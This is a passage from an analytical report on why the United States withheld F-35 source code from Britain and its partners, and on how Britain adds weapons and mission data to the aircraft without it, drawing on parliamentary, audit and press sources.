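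In the production phase, Britain's influence and its share of the cost both became more like those of the other partners. The development agreements had been bilateral, so Britain could negotiate special terms with the United States. The production memorandum was a single agreement among all nine partner countries, and each was to have a voice in decisions about further development. The JSF Executive Steering Board, which represented them, issued its *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008), changing the planned numbers of aircraft, in the names of all nine defence ministries. This suggests that the board worked by common agreement rather than by votes weighted by financial contribution.

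The partner levels still affected one thing, the order in which partners would be served in a shortage. Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts*, a page in a database of legal texts, reproduces the memorandum's section on contracts. Under clause 6.2.5, if the programme office could not meet every partner's request for aircraft or services, it would rank them by their contributions to the development phase, unless the steering board decided otherwise. Britain would come after the United States and before the other seven partners, which gave its $2 billion contribution some lasting value. But earlier delivery would not help Britain modify the aircraft once it had them.

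### How Britain could obtain a change to the aircraft

The contracting section shows what "upgrade" could mean in practice. If Britain wanted the F-35 to carry an improved ASRAAM, it would send the programme office a procurement request, which could include technical requirements unique to Britain and name its preferred contractor. Britain would pay the full cost of anything unique. The office would combine the request with other partners' requests where it could, and an American contracting officer would normally negotiate with the company.

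British staff could help plan the purchase and evaluate the company's proposal, but they could join the negotiations only if the contracting officer or agency agreed. They could ask to see the company's cost data, but if the company considered the data proprietary, the officer only had to use "best efforts" to obtain the company's consent. If the officer could not secure what Britain wanted, Britain could change or withdraw its request. Nobody could award the contract until Britain approved the amount it would pay. Britain had ten working days to do so, after which the Americans could treat the request as withdrawn.

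Britain thus had firm control over its own money but much less over the work. Only the contracting officer could direct the contractor under the contract, so a British commander with an urgent problem could not instruct Lockheed to rewrite a routine. The memorandum allowed the head of the programme to ask another partner to issue a contract under that partner's national rules. Britain might have been able to manage some work itself this way, but only if the head of the programme asked it to.

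This procedure fits the American reading of the Bush-Blair statement, because a partner could "upgrade" the aircraft by defining an improvement, paying for it and receiving it without ever seeing the source code. Whether this gave the partner operational sovereignty would depend on how quickly the Americans acted and whether they ever refused.

The clauses on information left Britain in a similar position. Contracting officers had to negotiate for the rights the memorandum required to use and disclose information. If they failed, or if a company reported that an existing licence prevented disclosure, the matter went to the steering board. Companies were to make their best efforts not to accept new restrictions. These terms could help Britain if a supplier's commercial interests prevented disclosure. They offered much less help against a refusal by the US government, because the memorandum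 also required contracts to comply with rules on security, export control and sensitive unclassified information. National disclosure policies still applied even when British staff took part in accepting major items bought on Britain's behalf.

Each partner government had to require its companies to use any export-controlled information they received only for purposes the memorandum authorised, and to pass it only to companies that had accepted the same limits. Under these terms, BAE Systems could not use controlled data from the American side of the F-35 programme to improve the Typhoon. A company that received data to bid for work and then lost could not use it for anything else.

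The memorandum also let partners choose between the F136 engine and its American rival, the F135, even though the Pentagon was trying to cancel the F136. This protected a possible market for Britain's Rolls-Royce, but only while Congress continued to fund the F136's development.

### Work shares and the right to leave

Under the memorandum, companies still had to compete for work. Buyers in most international arms deals demand offsets, which are extra contracts or investment to compensate their own economies, and Murch and Bolkcom report that this expectation made the memorandum difficult to negotiate. Canada's return, for example, was uncertain. When it signed, it expected to contribute more than C$500 million over 44 years and hoped for up to $7 billion in industrial opportunities, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. Canadian companies and research institutions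 had so far won contracts worth about C$157 million.

Signing the memorandum did not commit a partner to buy any aircraft. The numbers in its Annex A were estimates, and clause 3.2.1.1.1 made actual purchases subject to each country's laws and decisions. Openparliament.ca, a website that publishes Canadian parliamentary debates, quotes the clause in full. Partners did not always keep the estimates up to date. Canada's prime minister announced in May 2008 that the country would buy 65 aircraft, but a November 2009 amendment to Annex A still listed 80. Williams asked whether Canadian officials had misled the United States.

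A partner could also leave. In an interview reported in *Canada Would Face No Penalties for Withdrawal from JSF Program* (2010), Williams argued that Canada could withdraw without penalty at any time before signing its first purchase contract, then expected in 2014. A partner that had already placed orders would have to pay the cost of ending them. This agrees with clause 6.12 of the contracting section, which requires a partner that asks to cancel its part of a contract to pay any resulting extra costs.

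The loss of future work could be a much larger cost. A Canadian official told Parliament that if Canada left the memorandum, its companies could finish their existing contracts but would receive no new ones for a fleet of 3,000 to 5,000 aircraft. According to the testimony on openparliament.ca, work had already almost stopped going to Canada when it failed to commit to a purchase. The memorandum therefore gave partners an incentive to stay even when its terms allowed them to withdraw.

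Britain had more to lose in this way than Canada. Besides the work that BAE Systems already had, Rolls-Royce held the contract for the F-35B's lift fan. When Drayson signed in December 2006, he could truthfully say that Britain had not yet bought any aircraft. But if the Americans later disappointed him over source code, he would have to weigh the military's need to modify the aircraft against the manufacturing work at stake in Britain.

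## The 2009 refusal and the reasons for it

The Pentagon ruled out sharing the electronic warfare software in February 2009, nine months before it ruled out sharing any of the source code. Foreign customers had been asking whether they could customise this software or fit their own systems, and Major General Charles Davis, who ran the programme, said no, according to *JSF Secrets to Stay Secret* (2009), a post on Aviation Week's blog. Two Israeli firms, Elbit and Elta, had hoped to work on this part of the aircraft because Israel and the United States face different threats. Davis said that involving them was "not an option", but that Israel could submit its requirements through Lockheed Martin and other contractors, and that software changes could meet them.

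Jon Schreiber, the head of the programme's international affairs, extended the refusal to all of the source code in an interview that Reuters published on 24 November 2009. He said that no partner would receive it. Israel, which had asked for the code as part of a possible purchase of up to 75 aircraft, would not get it either. Schreiber said of the decision that "nobody's happy with it completely" but "everybody's satisfied and understands".

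The United States planned to set up a "reprogramming facility", probably at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, instead of releasing the code. The facility's staff would integrate software changes and send new "operational flight programs", the executable software that runs on board, to everyone flying the aircraft. Schreiber said partners would therefore have ways to upgrade their aircraft without the code, but he did not explain who would decide which changes came first. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009) pointed out that the terms for allies' use of the facility were missing.

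Britain's Ministry of Defence replied two weeks later that it had the data it needed "at this stage of the programme" and was confident that it would continue to receive enough to meet its requirements for operational sovereignty. It added that this remained the basis of the 2006 agreements. Reuters' headline, *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*, went further than the ministry, which had referred only to "data". That could mean anything from a wiring diagram to the whole program. An American official had just denied the source code to everyone, so the ministry had good reason to mention it by name if it still expected to receive it.

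### What became of the 2006 promise

Several observers treated Schreiber's announcement as a reversal. Defense Industry Daily cited reports that the United States was "backtracking". Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues (2010) wrote in *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* that the president and prime minister had resolved the dispute in 2006 and that the United States had reopened it. The Congressional Research Service told Congress that the Pentagon had decided not to share "critical technologies" with Britain, a broader claim than anything in the interview it cited.

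The 2009 refusal would be a reversal only if the United States had agreed in 2006 to release the source code, and no public document shows that it did. The Bush-Blair statement promised Britain the ability to upgrade the aircraft but did not specify what information this would require. A more specific promise could exist in secret. Defense Industry Daily reported that Kenneth Krieg, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, and Sir Peter Spencer, Britain's procurement chief, signed a statement of principles in July 2006, with classified annexes to follow that would set out procedures for specific technologies. If an annex promised the source code, Schreiber contradicted it, but Britain never publicly accused the United States of breaking such a promise.

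Britain's silence is weak evidence because Britain had other reasons not to complain. The US Senate was then considering a treaty to ease export licensing for British defence trade generally, after Congress had blocked an earlier attempt in 2005. A congressional source warned in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* that if Britain got the treaty and then rejected the F-35 over source code, Washington would see this as endangering the special relationship. Britain had also put $2 billion into the aircraft and designed its carriers around it.

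The United States probably narrowed the promise. It kept the part about operating and employing the aircraft, but on upgrades it gave Britain much less than British politicians had asked for. In 2005 the House of Commons Defence Committee had called for the ability to "undertake future upgrades independently", in a passage that Moore and colleagues quote. After 2009, Britain could define an upgrade and pay for it, but had to rely on Americans to write the software.

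British ministers have since described operational sovereignty more modestly. In the Ministry of Defence's *F-35 Aircraft* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, Lord Coaker defined it as freedom to operate the aircraft when and where Britain chooses. He added that Britain could "procure critical capabilities to be located in the UK", as the UK Defence Journal reported. Neither includes a right to modify the aircraft.

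Britain is also waiting a long time for upgrades it has requested, such as the ability to carry Spear 3, a British missile that pilots can launch from a safe distance. The National Audit Office's *The UK’s F-35 capability* (2025) gives the early 2030s as the expected date for the full capability. The delay does not prove bad faith, because the Americans are waiting for upgrades too. Bloomberg's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's testers found the programme delivered no new combat capability in 2025. But Britain has little influence over which upgrades come first. Sophy Antrobus, a British air-power researcher, warned that its small order pushes it "further down the pile" in Washington, the UK Defence Journal reported.

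### Secrets in the code

Schreiber gave no reason for the refusal in the published interview. The explanations in circulation come from other officials, from Lockheed and from analysts.

Officials have come close to saying that the code is too secret to share. Both governments promised in 2006 to protect the programme's sensitive technologies, and Aviation Week described the electronic warfare software that Davis refused to open as "super-classified". Among other things, this software controls a device that sends false information into enemy sensors.

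An enemy who read the code could learn which features of a radar pulse the software ignores, and then build a radar that the F-35 would mistake for something harmless. The enemy might also learn to recognise the aircraft's false signals and filter them out. The code could also reveal information about the aircraft's stealth. For example, software that guides a pilot around a radar needs an estimate of the range at which that radar can detect the aircraft.

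The strongest objection is that secrecy of this kind justifies withholding only some of the code. Britain's safety inspectors needed to check the flight controls, and code that balances a lift fan against an engine reveals little about how the aircraft sorts radar signals. Yet according to *Joint Strike Fighter Systems*, an article on the aircraft's software, the United States would not share even individual modules of the code with Britain.

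Britain was also already receiving secrets in the same fields. A minister told Parliament in 2003 that British representatives had signed ten technical assistance agreements for the development phase. The agreements could cover classified technology, and they dealt with subjects including electronic warfare, mission systems and software (full list in Hansard, 2003). An official who trusted Britain with classified information about the electronic warfare system would need another reason to refuse it the code.

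One such reason is that a description of a system is less useful to a thief than its source code. The objection is therefore persuasive for flight controls but much weaker for radar. Britain's most urgent military need was to correct the aircraft when it misidentified a new radar, which required the modules that the United States had most reason to protect.

### Leaks through partners

American officials had worried for years that F-35 technology would leak through foreign companies. In a 2006 audit, *Controls Over the Export of Joint Strike Fighter Technology*, the Department of Defense Inspector General warned that unauthorised access could let such companies counter or copy it. Contractors had reported more than 400,000 exports between March 2003 and November 2004 under an accelerated procedure for unclassified data and services. The auditors found weaknesses in the controls. But the audit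 is only indirect evidence about the source code, because it defined technical data as information "other than software".

In 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general examined BAE Systems, which was building parts of the F-35 while also working on the rival Typhoon. The auditors wrote that F-35 technology "may have been compromised by unauthorized access" at the company's facilities and in its computers, as quoted in ENN's *Pentagon inspector faults U.S. oversight of BAE*. BAE replied that the auditors had found no instance of unauthorised access, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That October, thirteen months before Schreiber's interview, the inspector general withdrew the audit because it lacked sufficient evidence for its conclusion, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

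The claim that sharing source code with Britain would lead to a leak comes from an anonymous source. *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* quotes a "close observer" of the programme as saying that sharing the code would turn the British aircraft into a "Trojan Horse". The observer worried that citizens of other European Union countries worked for Britain and that Washington could not be sure of them. No official gave this reason publicly in 2009, so it is best treated as an inference about official thinking.

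Thieves have taken F-35 data several times, both from American companies and from allies. In an early and minor case in May 2001, a petty thief in London stole a British officer's laptop containing details of the aircraft's progress, according to The Conversation. The Ministry of Defence eventually recovered the laptop.

In April 2009, seven months before Schreiber's interview, Gorman, Cole and Dreazen of the Wall Street Journal reported a far larger theft. They wrote that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the aircraft's design and electronics in break-ins going back at least to 2007. The intruders had entered through the networks of two or three contractors, which the newspaper did not name, and at least one breach appeared to involve Turkey and another American ally. Former officials said the attacks seemed to come from China, which denied involvement.

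These intruders compromised the system that diagnoses maintenance problems in flight. The officials said the intruders did not reach the most sensitive material, which was on computers without an internet connection, and that the flight controls and sensors were isolated in the same way. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2009) likewise reported that contractors had kept the source code off the internet. But the intruders had encrypted the data as they copied it, so investigators could not tell exactly what had been taken, and the belief that the source code was safe depended on where contractors had stored it.

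Su Bin, a Chinese citizen living in Canada, admitted taking part in a conspiracy in which Chinese military officers hacked into American defense contractors' networks from October 2008 to March 2014, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. A court sentenced him to 46 months in prison. The hackers took about 630,000 files on Boeing's C-17 transport aircraft, as well as data on the F-35 and F-22. The Council on Foreign Relations listed detailed drawings, measurements of parts, outlines of wiring and piping, and flight test data among the stolen information, but did not list source code.

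Stolen data can be valuable even without the source code. Bob Work, the deputy secretary of defense, acknowledged that information stolen from American contractors had helped China develop its own systems (*Chinese Man Pleads Guilty to Stealing US Military Aircraft Data*, 2016).

The best-documented loss from an allied company began in July 2016, when hackers broke into an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, learned of it only in November. The hackers took about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it subject to ITAR, according to *F-35 stealth fighter data stolen in Australia defence hack* (2017). The data included technical information on the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft, smart bombs and naval vessels. Mitchell Clarke of the directorate told a conference in October 2017 that the attacker had gained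 "full, unfettered access" to the firm's systems, iTnews reported. Christopher Pyne, the minister for defence industry, called the stolen data commercial and said none of it was classified, according to ARN. No public account mentions source code.

These cases show that data can be stolen from American companies as well as foreign ones. Su's group stole from American companies for more than five years. The Australian firm also lost controlled data, but a subcontractor of that size would not have needed the source code even if Australia's government had held a copy.

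The thefts do support a more modest argument for keeping few copies and storing them offline. Suppose each state holding the code had a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen in any year, independently of the others. Over 20 years, a single holder would have about an 18 per cent chance of a theft. With Britain as a second holder, the chance of at least one theft would rise to 33 per cent, and with all nine founding states it would reach 84 per cent. These numbers are invented and the real risks are unknown, but they illustrate why a cautious official might accept one trusted partner and still fear a rule that admitted all eight partners.

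### The precedent for other partners

If Britain had received the code, Italy and the Netherlands could have asked for it too, followed by the Level III partners and Israel. American officials presumably wanted to avoid this, but none is on record as saying so in 2009. Schreiber's "everybody" is consistent with that motive, since refusing every partner spared him from explaining why one deserved more than another. The end of the partner levels in 2006 had also made it harder to treat Britain as a special case.

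However, the United States routinely distinguishes between allies. Under the National Disclosure Policy, officials decide country by country what to release, so a release to Britain would not have entitled Turkey to anything. Washington could also have defended an exception by citing the size of Britain's contribution.

Refusing everyone also set a precedent. Moore and colleagues, who had raised the source code dispute in an earlier paper, thought other countries would ask what they could expect if the United States treated its closest ally this way. They accepted that the United States was fully justified in protecting its most advanced technology, but they worried that its policies discouraged allies from joining American-led programmes and that Americans might not realise how much.

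### One version for the whole fleet

Lockheed gave the only explanation that appeared alongside Schreiber's interview. Its spokesman John Kent told Reuters that the partners recognised the complexity of the software and planned to upgrade the aircraft "as an operational community". He said this would keep it at the cutting edge while meeting the programme's "affordability objectives". Schreiber's plan to send new software to everyone flying the aircraft followed the same logic.

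The argument is strongest once a partner has made its own changes. Suppose Britain rewrites the routine that sorts radar pulses. A year later, Lockheed releases a new version of the software that fixes unrelated faults and adds a weapon. British programmers must copy their change into the new version, check whether Lockheed has altered anything the routine depends on, and test the result. Otherwise, Britain has to give up either its own routine or Lockheed's improvements. Britain would face the same choice with every release, and if eight partners made their own changes, there could be eight more versions to maintain.

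Safety certification adds to the cost of a separate British version. Engineers certify a particular version of the software, so evidence that Lockheed's version is safe does not automatically cover a British one. Neither Schreiber nor Kent mentioned certification, but it is reasonable to infer from their emphasis on shared upgrades that it was a concern.

None of this explains why Britain could not read the code, since reading it creates no new version. The United States was also willing to accept some variation in the software as long as Americans did the work. StrategyPage reported that the United States had offered to have American engineers integrate Israeli software into the basic package.

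Relying on one central team has also proved risky, because every operator has to wait when that team falls behind, as happened with recent upgrades. Still, the record does not show that partners would have done better by themselves.

### Lockheed's rights and the upgrade business

The American government did not have the right to give away some of the F-35's data. The Pentagon awarded the contract under an approach called Total System Performance, in which the contractor would own the programme for the system's entire life. The government did not obtain the rights to the data needed to maintain the aircraft. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, called this "acquisition malpractice" in 2023 and said that such an approach gives the contractor "a perpetual monopoly" (Losey, 2025, *Allvin*).

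According to Losey's summary of GAO's September 2023 findings, the US military struggled to sustain the aircraft on its own because it lacked rights to the technical data, and repairs took longer. If a component fails and the military has neither the drawings nor the repair instructions, technicians with the skill to fix it may still have to send it back to a contractor.

The share of time that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in the 2021 fiscal year to 44 per cent in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Missing data rights cannot account for all of that decline. GAO also points to a shortage of spare parts, and the military relies on contractors partly for reasons other than data.

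The Pentagon has also had trouble obtaining rights to software. In November 2019, Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who then ran the programme, said that a dispute with Lockheed over nine algorithms was holding up a simulator (Host, 2019). The United States was paying for most of the programme but could not freely use the algorithms in its own test facility. The simulator was to test a software model of the F-35 in conditions that are hard to reproduce in flight, and the Pentagon needed the results before it could approve full-rate production.

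GAO's findings do not show that the American government had as little access to the source code as Britain. Much of what GAO found missing was repair data, and government programmers have since gained a role in maintaining the on-board software. But a partner that wanted the code may have needed permission from Lockheed as well as from Washington.

Schreiber did not mention intellectual property, so its role in the refusal is an inference from these later disputes. The main objection to this inference is that owners can sell licences. If Lockheed's rights had been the only obstacle, Schreiber could have told Britain to negotiate a price with the company. Instead, he announced that the United States would not release the code, which suggests the government would have refused even if Lockheed had agreed.

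Some analysts suspect a commercial motive, because whoever controls the code also controls a long and profitable business in upgrades. *Joint Strike Fighter Systems* cites a rule of thumb that maintaining such software costs about 40 per cent as much as developing it, even without major new capabilities. Defense Industry Daily raised the possibility that Lockheed could stall or block upgrades that would help competing products. A British missile could be one such product, since a partner that cannot get it onto the aircraft in time may buy an American one. StrategyPage claimed, without citing a source, that foreign users would get custom software as quickly and cheaply as if their own programmers had written it, but the long wait for Spear 3 makes this hard to believe.

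The strongest argument against the commercial explanation is that the Pentagon announced the refusal and, as Lockheed's largest customer for the aircraft, pays for the monopoly that Kendall complained about. American officials may have welcomed the extra work for American companies, but there is no public evidence that this drove the decision.

The Air Force has tried to avoid the same dependence with its next fighter, the Boeing F-47. General David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May 2025 that the service had "more ownership of the tech base" than on the F-35. The government had guided the reference architecture, a plan for the aircraft's design, production and support, and owned the mission systems. Other companies could contribute, Allvin said, "but we own the development, the upgrade".

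The Air Force was now asking its contractor for much the same freedom that Britain had sought from the United States in 2006. But if an ally buys the F-47 and wants its source code, US government ownership will only remove the need for the contractor's consent. The ally will still need Washington's.

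## What partners can change without the source code

A partner without the source code can still choose which radars its F-35s recognise, train its own crews and do much of its own maintenance. Britain calls this "freedom of action", meaning that it can use the aircraft whenever and wherever it chooses. The National Audit Office says Britain needs its own mission data, training and maintenance for this, and a way to check that its aircraft are still stealthy. Britain depends on the American-led programme for upgrades.

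The auditors also report that the 2006 production memorandum has a bilateral annex setting out Britain's requirements for operational sovereignty. The annex is not public, so the best evidence of what Britain obtained is what it has built since. Britain planned five facilities to give it freedom of action and has finished four: a training centre, a maintenance hangar, an operations centre and a shared reprogramming laboratory in Florida. Of these, only the laboratory lets Britain change how the aircraft interprets what its sensors detect.

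The fifth facility, which would measure how well each aircraft avoids detection, was due to open in 2021. The Ministry of Defence postponed it to save money and now expects it in the 2030s. Until then, the ministry plans to send two aircraft a year to a similar facility in Italy. The Public Accounts Committee's *F-35 fighter jets' wings clipped by complacent MoD's short-termism, PAC report finds* lists this delay among the ministry's short-term decisions. Britain's own budget, rather than American secrecy, limits its freedom of action here.

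### How a mission data file is made

The work starts with intelligence. Suppose an enemy switches on a new air-defence radar and a surveillance aircraft records it. Analysts measure its frequencies and pulse patterns and try to identify the missile system it belongs to. For *Software Upgradeability and the F-35 Global Enterprise*, McLaughlin (2019) interviewed the officers setting up this work for Australia. Their data generally came from intelligence agencies in Australia and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). Data gathered for older fighters such as the Hornet still worked, but the F-35 could use more detail.

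The analysts' findings then have to go into a database in the right form and order, or the next tools cannot read them. Australia was developing software called Ghosthawk to do this and to store digital models of threats and responses. It wanted to use Ghosthawk for its other aircraft too, so a partner can do at least some of this step with its own tools.

Next, engineers build the file by adding the new radar to the threat library, with the measurements that should identify it, and filling in the data that the aircraft's other systems need. Group Captain Guy Adams told McLaughlin that an F-35 file has substantially more components than a Hornet's library. Jennings reports in *Lockheed Martin to upgrade F-35 mission data lab* that Lockheed supplied the laboratory's first tools and test line.

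The engineers then test the file on real F-35 hardware in the laboratory. Simulators feed imitation radar signals into the hardware, and the engineers watch how it responds. If the hardware misidentifies the new radar as harmless, they correct the entry and repeat the test.

Finally, crews load the finished file from a portable hard drive before flight, as Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line* describes. Laboratory staff stay in touch with the pilots to find out how well the files work.

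The officers McLaughlin interviewed did not mention any American approval of individual files. A Lockheed official told Jennings that the laboratory lets its members reprogramme quickly for "sovereign missions". American influence comes earlier, through the resources the laboratory depends on. It is on a US Air Force base and employs American contractors. Some of its intelligence comes from the United States, which decides what to release. The US Naval Air Systems Command signs the contracts with Lockheed for new tools and test equipment, so British engineers who need a better simulator have to get it through the programme. Commander Chris Wilcox, who led the unit in 2024, said its success "isn't possible without the unwavering support of the U.S.", according to DVIDS (2024), the US military's media service.

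The laboratory's tools and test hardware also have to change when Lockheed changes the on-board software or fits new sensors. Air Vice-Marshal Leigh Gordon, who managed Australia's F-35 programme, told McLaughlin he expected the programme to consider the laboratories whenever it planned an upgrade.

### The laboratories

Britain shares its laboratory with Australia and Canada. Lockheed first set up the equipment at its factory in Fort Worth, Texas, and the staff began moving into a building at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in 2018. The laboratory formally opened in February 2020, after it had shown it could deliver mission data files. AviationPros' *United Kingdom, Australia Open F-35 Lab at Eglin AFB* (2020) described it as a $200 million facility with more than 100 staff, including Lockheed employees and other contractors. Two years earlier, the team had little or no experience with the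 F-35.

Britain had spent £51 million on the laboratory by 2025, according to the National Audit Office. That is less than half a per cent of the £11 billion it had spent on the F-35 overall. The £51 million is the figure before a $45 million rebate that Britain received when Canada joined in 2024.

In April 2024, Britain and Australia turned the laboratory into a military unit, No. 80 Squadron. Canada, which had formally stayed in the partnership while it reconsidered buying the aircraft, sent its first two officers that summer. It planned to add six or seven people a year from 2025 until it had more than 20 (King, 2024, *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team*).

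The laboratory was still expanding in 2026. *Mobile District supports F-35 mission at Eglin AFB* (Walker, 2025) reports that US Army engineers had nearly finished a new 35,000-square-foot building in June 2025. Equipping the laboratory takes longer. One Lockheed contract, worth up to $213.3 million and due to run until July 2027, includes an additional line for producing and testing files. Another, worth $106.9 million and running until December 2029, is meant to bring the laboratory to full operating capability and prepare it for Block 4, the F-35's current package of upgrades.

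The American laboratory is next door, and Norway and Italy share another one nearby. The US Navy hosts a fourth at Point Mugu, California, for Foreign Military Sales customers and for partners that have neither built a laboratory nor contributed to one. The Americans and their partners help each other. Adams told McLaughlin that specialists from the British and Australian side were giving training courses and working with the American laboratory.

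### Whether the groups follow trust or money

Payments do not seem to have decided which countries share a laboratory. Britain shares one with Australia and Canada, though it paid more than ten times as much towards the F-35's development as either of them. Grouping by payment would more likely have put Britain with the two Level II partners, Italy and the Netherlands. Italy shares a laboratory with Norway, a Level III partner, and the Netherlands belongs to neither group.

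Intelligence ties explain Britain's group much better. All three members belong to the Five Eyes, and the United States is the only other F-35 partner that does. McLaughlin also notes that the three share strategic interests and generally face similar American export and security requirements. They can also work from much of the same intelligence without first removing what one of them is not allowed to see.

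Willingness to pay seems to have mattered as well as trust. Norway, Italy and the Netherlands are all NATO allies outside the Five Eyes, yet only two of them share a laboratory. Gordon described Point Mugu as the place for partners that had not "built or contributed to" a laboratory. The rebate on Canada's entry suggests that Canada had to pay its share, however much the others trusted it.

The most likely explanation is that intelligence ties determined which countries could work together, and money determined whether a country had a laboratory at all. What a country had paid for development seems to have mattered little. This is an inference from only two shared laboratories.

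### Israel's exception

Israel went further than any partner in adding its own systems to the F-35, although it was never a partner and did not receive the source code. It ordered its first aircraft in 2010 despite the previous year's refusals, and in 2011 Washington reportedly agreed to let it add its own electronic warfare systems and missiles. The state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries developed a command and communications system for the Israeli version, the F-35I. The first of these aircraft reached Israel in December 2016.

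The Israeli communications system runs on top of Lockheed's core software, much as an app runs on a phone. In this kind of arrangement, the core software sends certain information to the added program and accepts certain instructions from it through a defined interface. Israeli engineers can rewrite their program without seeing the core code. Lockheed can update the core without merging in Israeli changes, as long as the interface stays the same. This avoids much of the trouble that a separately modified British version would have caused.

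In November 2020 Israel also received an F-35 equipped for flight tests, so it can test its own weapons and equipment at home. Britain, by contrast, depends on the American programme for aircraft to test its missiles.

An added program can use only the information that the interface supplies so, like a mission data file, it cannot be used to recognise a radar by a property that Lockheed's software does not measure. Israeli equipment with its own receivers could avoid this limit, but there is no detailed public account of how far Israel can supplement the aircraft's original electronic warfare system.

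Politics explains why Israel obtained these rights better than money does. As a security cooperation participant, Israel was to pay less than any partner, and it buys its F-35s largely with American military aid. Since 2008, US law has required that arms sales to other Middle Eastern states not undermine Israel's "qualitative military edge", its ability to defeat regional threats with better weapons and training rather than greater numbers. Israel also had companies with suitable systems and long experience of modifying American fighters.

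Being outside the partnership may even have helped Israel. It bought its aircraft through a bilateral sale, so Washington could agree to a national version without negotiating with eight partners who planned to upgrade a common fleet. Britain could in principle have asked for a similar interface, but it would probably have been less useful for British missiles, because releasing a weapon from the internal bay involves Lockheed's core software.

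### Meteor and Spear 3

Britain has put several of its own weapons on the F-35 without having the source code, including two versions of the ASRAAM air-to-air missile and two of the Paveway IV guided bomb. Air Commodore Nick Lowe, who was responsible for the British programme, described them at a parliamentary hearing in September 2025 (Public Accounts Committee, *The UK's F-35 stealth fighter capability*, 2025). In these cases, Britain got the upgrades it wanted while the American-led programme kept control of the software.

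Two newer missiles have taken much longer. Meteor, a long-range missile for attacking other aircraft, is already in service on other fighters. The European company MBDA is still developing Spear 3, a small cruise missile for attacking air defences and other ground targets from more than 100 kilometres away. Without Spear 3, British pilots have to use Paveway IV, which lacks the range to hit every ground target from a safe distance. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the British armed forces, told the committee that the lack of a longer-range weapon was his biggest concern about the aircraft's capability.

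To add a missile, Britain needs laboratories and test aircraft from the programme, and a software release that includes the weapon. Any partner can request a change, but the National Audit Office found that influence matters a great deal. Britain pays 4.6 per cent of the partners' shared costs, compared with 81.9 per cent for the United States, and has 38 of the roughly 2,000 staff in the programme office. It has ordered only 48 of the 138 aircraft it says it will buy, and British officials worry that this weakens their position.

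Britain had more formal power during the development phase, when it held 25 per cent of the votes on design and development decisions, according to the auditors. UK Defence Journal's *SPEAR 3 integration on F-35B a priority, says minister* reports that Spear 3 was originally due to be added to the aircraft with the Block 3 software, part of the development phase. It then slipped to Block 4, part of the production phase, when Britain's early $2 billion gave it less say.

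The dates for Spear 3 have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 a British minister blamed part of the delay on "interdependencies with international partners" (Hill, 2025, *UK revise SPEAR 3 baseline to be finalised in 2026*). That May, the Ministry of Defence admitted it had low confidence in all its dates. In April 2026 another minister, Luke Pollard, said the missile should start to reach squadrons in the 2028-29 financial year. But according to UK Defence Journal's *Delayed SPEAR 3 review note set for imminent submission* (2026), the target had been late 2028 before the ministry began revising the schedule, so Pollard's date may repeat the old target rather than improve on it. The ministry had not yet approved the new schedule.

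| Item | Earlier target | Later estimate | Most recent target reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor on British F-35s | December 2024 | Early 2030s | Early 2030s |
| Spear 3 on British F-35s | December 2024 | Late 2028, then early 2030s | From 2028-29, not yet approved |
| Block 4 upgrade complete | 2022 | 2029 | 2031 at the earliest, with fewer capabilities |

An F-35B carried Spear 3 in flight for the first time in January 2026, and a later test flight carried four inert missiles in the internal bay. *The Defence Investment Plan*, which the UK government published in June 2026, allocates £460 million to the missile over four years.

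### The late Block 4 upgrade

Block 4 adds weapons and improves the aircraft's electronic warfare, communications and navigation. In 2013 the Ministry of Defence expected all of it by 2022. A decade later the forecast was 2029, and by mid-2025 the programme office was telling Britain to expect it in 2033. The National Audit Office attributes the delay to trouble developing the technology and to the growing number of capabilities the partners requested.

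The programme has since reduced the package. GAO found in September 2025 that it would include only some of the original 66 capabilities and those added later. The smaller version should be complete in 2031 "at the earliest", according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise* (2025). Some capabilities that need an improved engine will wait until about 2033, and the programme dropped others because they no longer met military needs. Knighton told the committee that month that he could not give a definite date for Britain's Spear 3 because the programme had not finalised the contents and timetable of Block 4.

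Many Block 4 capabilities depend on Technology Refresh 3, an upgrade whose computers arrived before their software was stable. Testing problems halted F-35 deliveries for a year. Lockheed planned to deliver the first combat-ready aircraft with the new equipment in 2026, three years late, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Government Accountability Office warns Lockheed Martin's F-35 Block 4 upgrades face delays*. Britain received no aircraft between November 2023 and December 2024. It could have accepted some earlier with reduced capability, but they would have needed upgrading later.

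The delay has also hurt American forces. The share of time that US F-35s could perform all their assigned missions fell from 38 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 per cent in 2025. US Air Force officials attributed part of the 2025 decline in readiness to new aircraft that could not perform their missions because the software was late, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). Scarce parts and corrosion also contributed.

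### How much the missing source code matters

Having the source code would have done little to bring Spear 3 into service sooner. The National Audit Office found that the missile's supplier had performed poorly, partly because it lacked enough qualified people. The Ministry of Defence had also agreed commercial terms that did not prioritise delivery, and the missile was waiting for a key component from the United States. Knighton said the missile also relied on Block 4, so Calvin Bailey, a member of Parliament, went too far when he described the problem at the September 2025 hearing as "supplier failings, not integration failings". The committee's October report blamed both the supplier and the F-35's software, according to UK Defence Journal's *MPs warn F-35 jet faces critical gaps and rising costs*.

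British access to the code would also not have produced the new computers that much of Block 4 requires. British programmers might have fixed some faults in the new software, but they could just as easily have created a second version while the programme was still struggling to finish the first.

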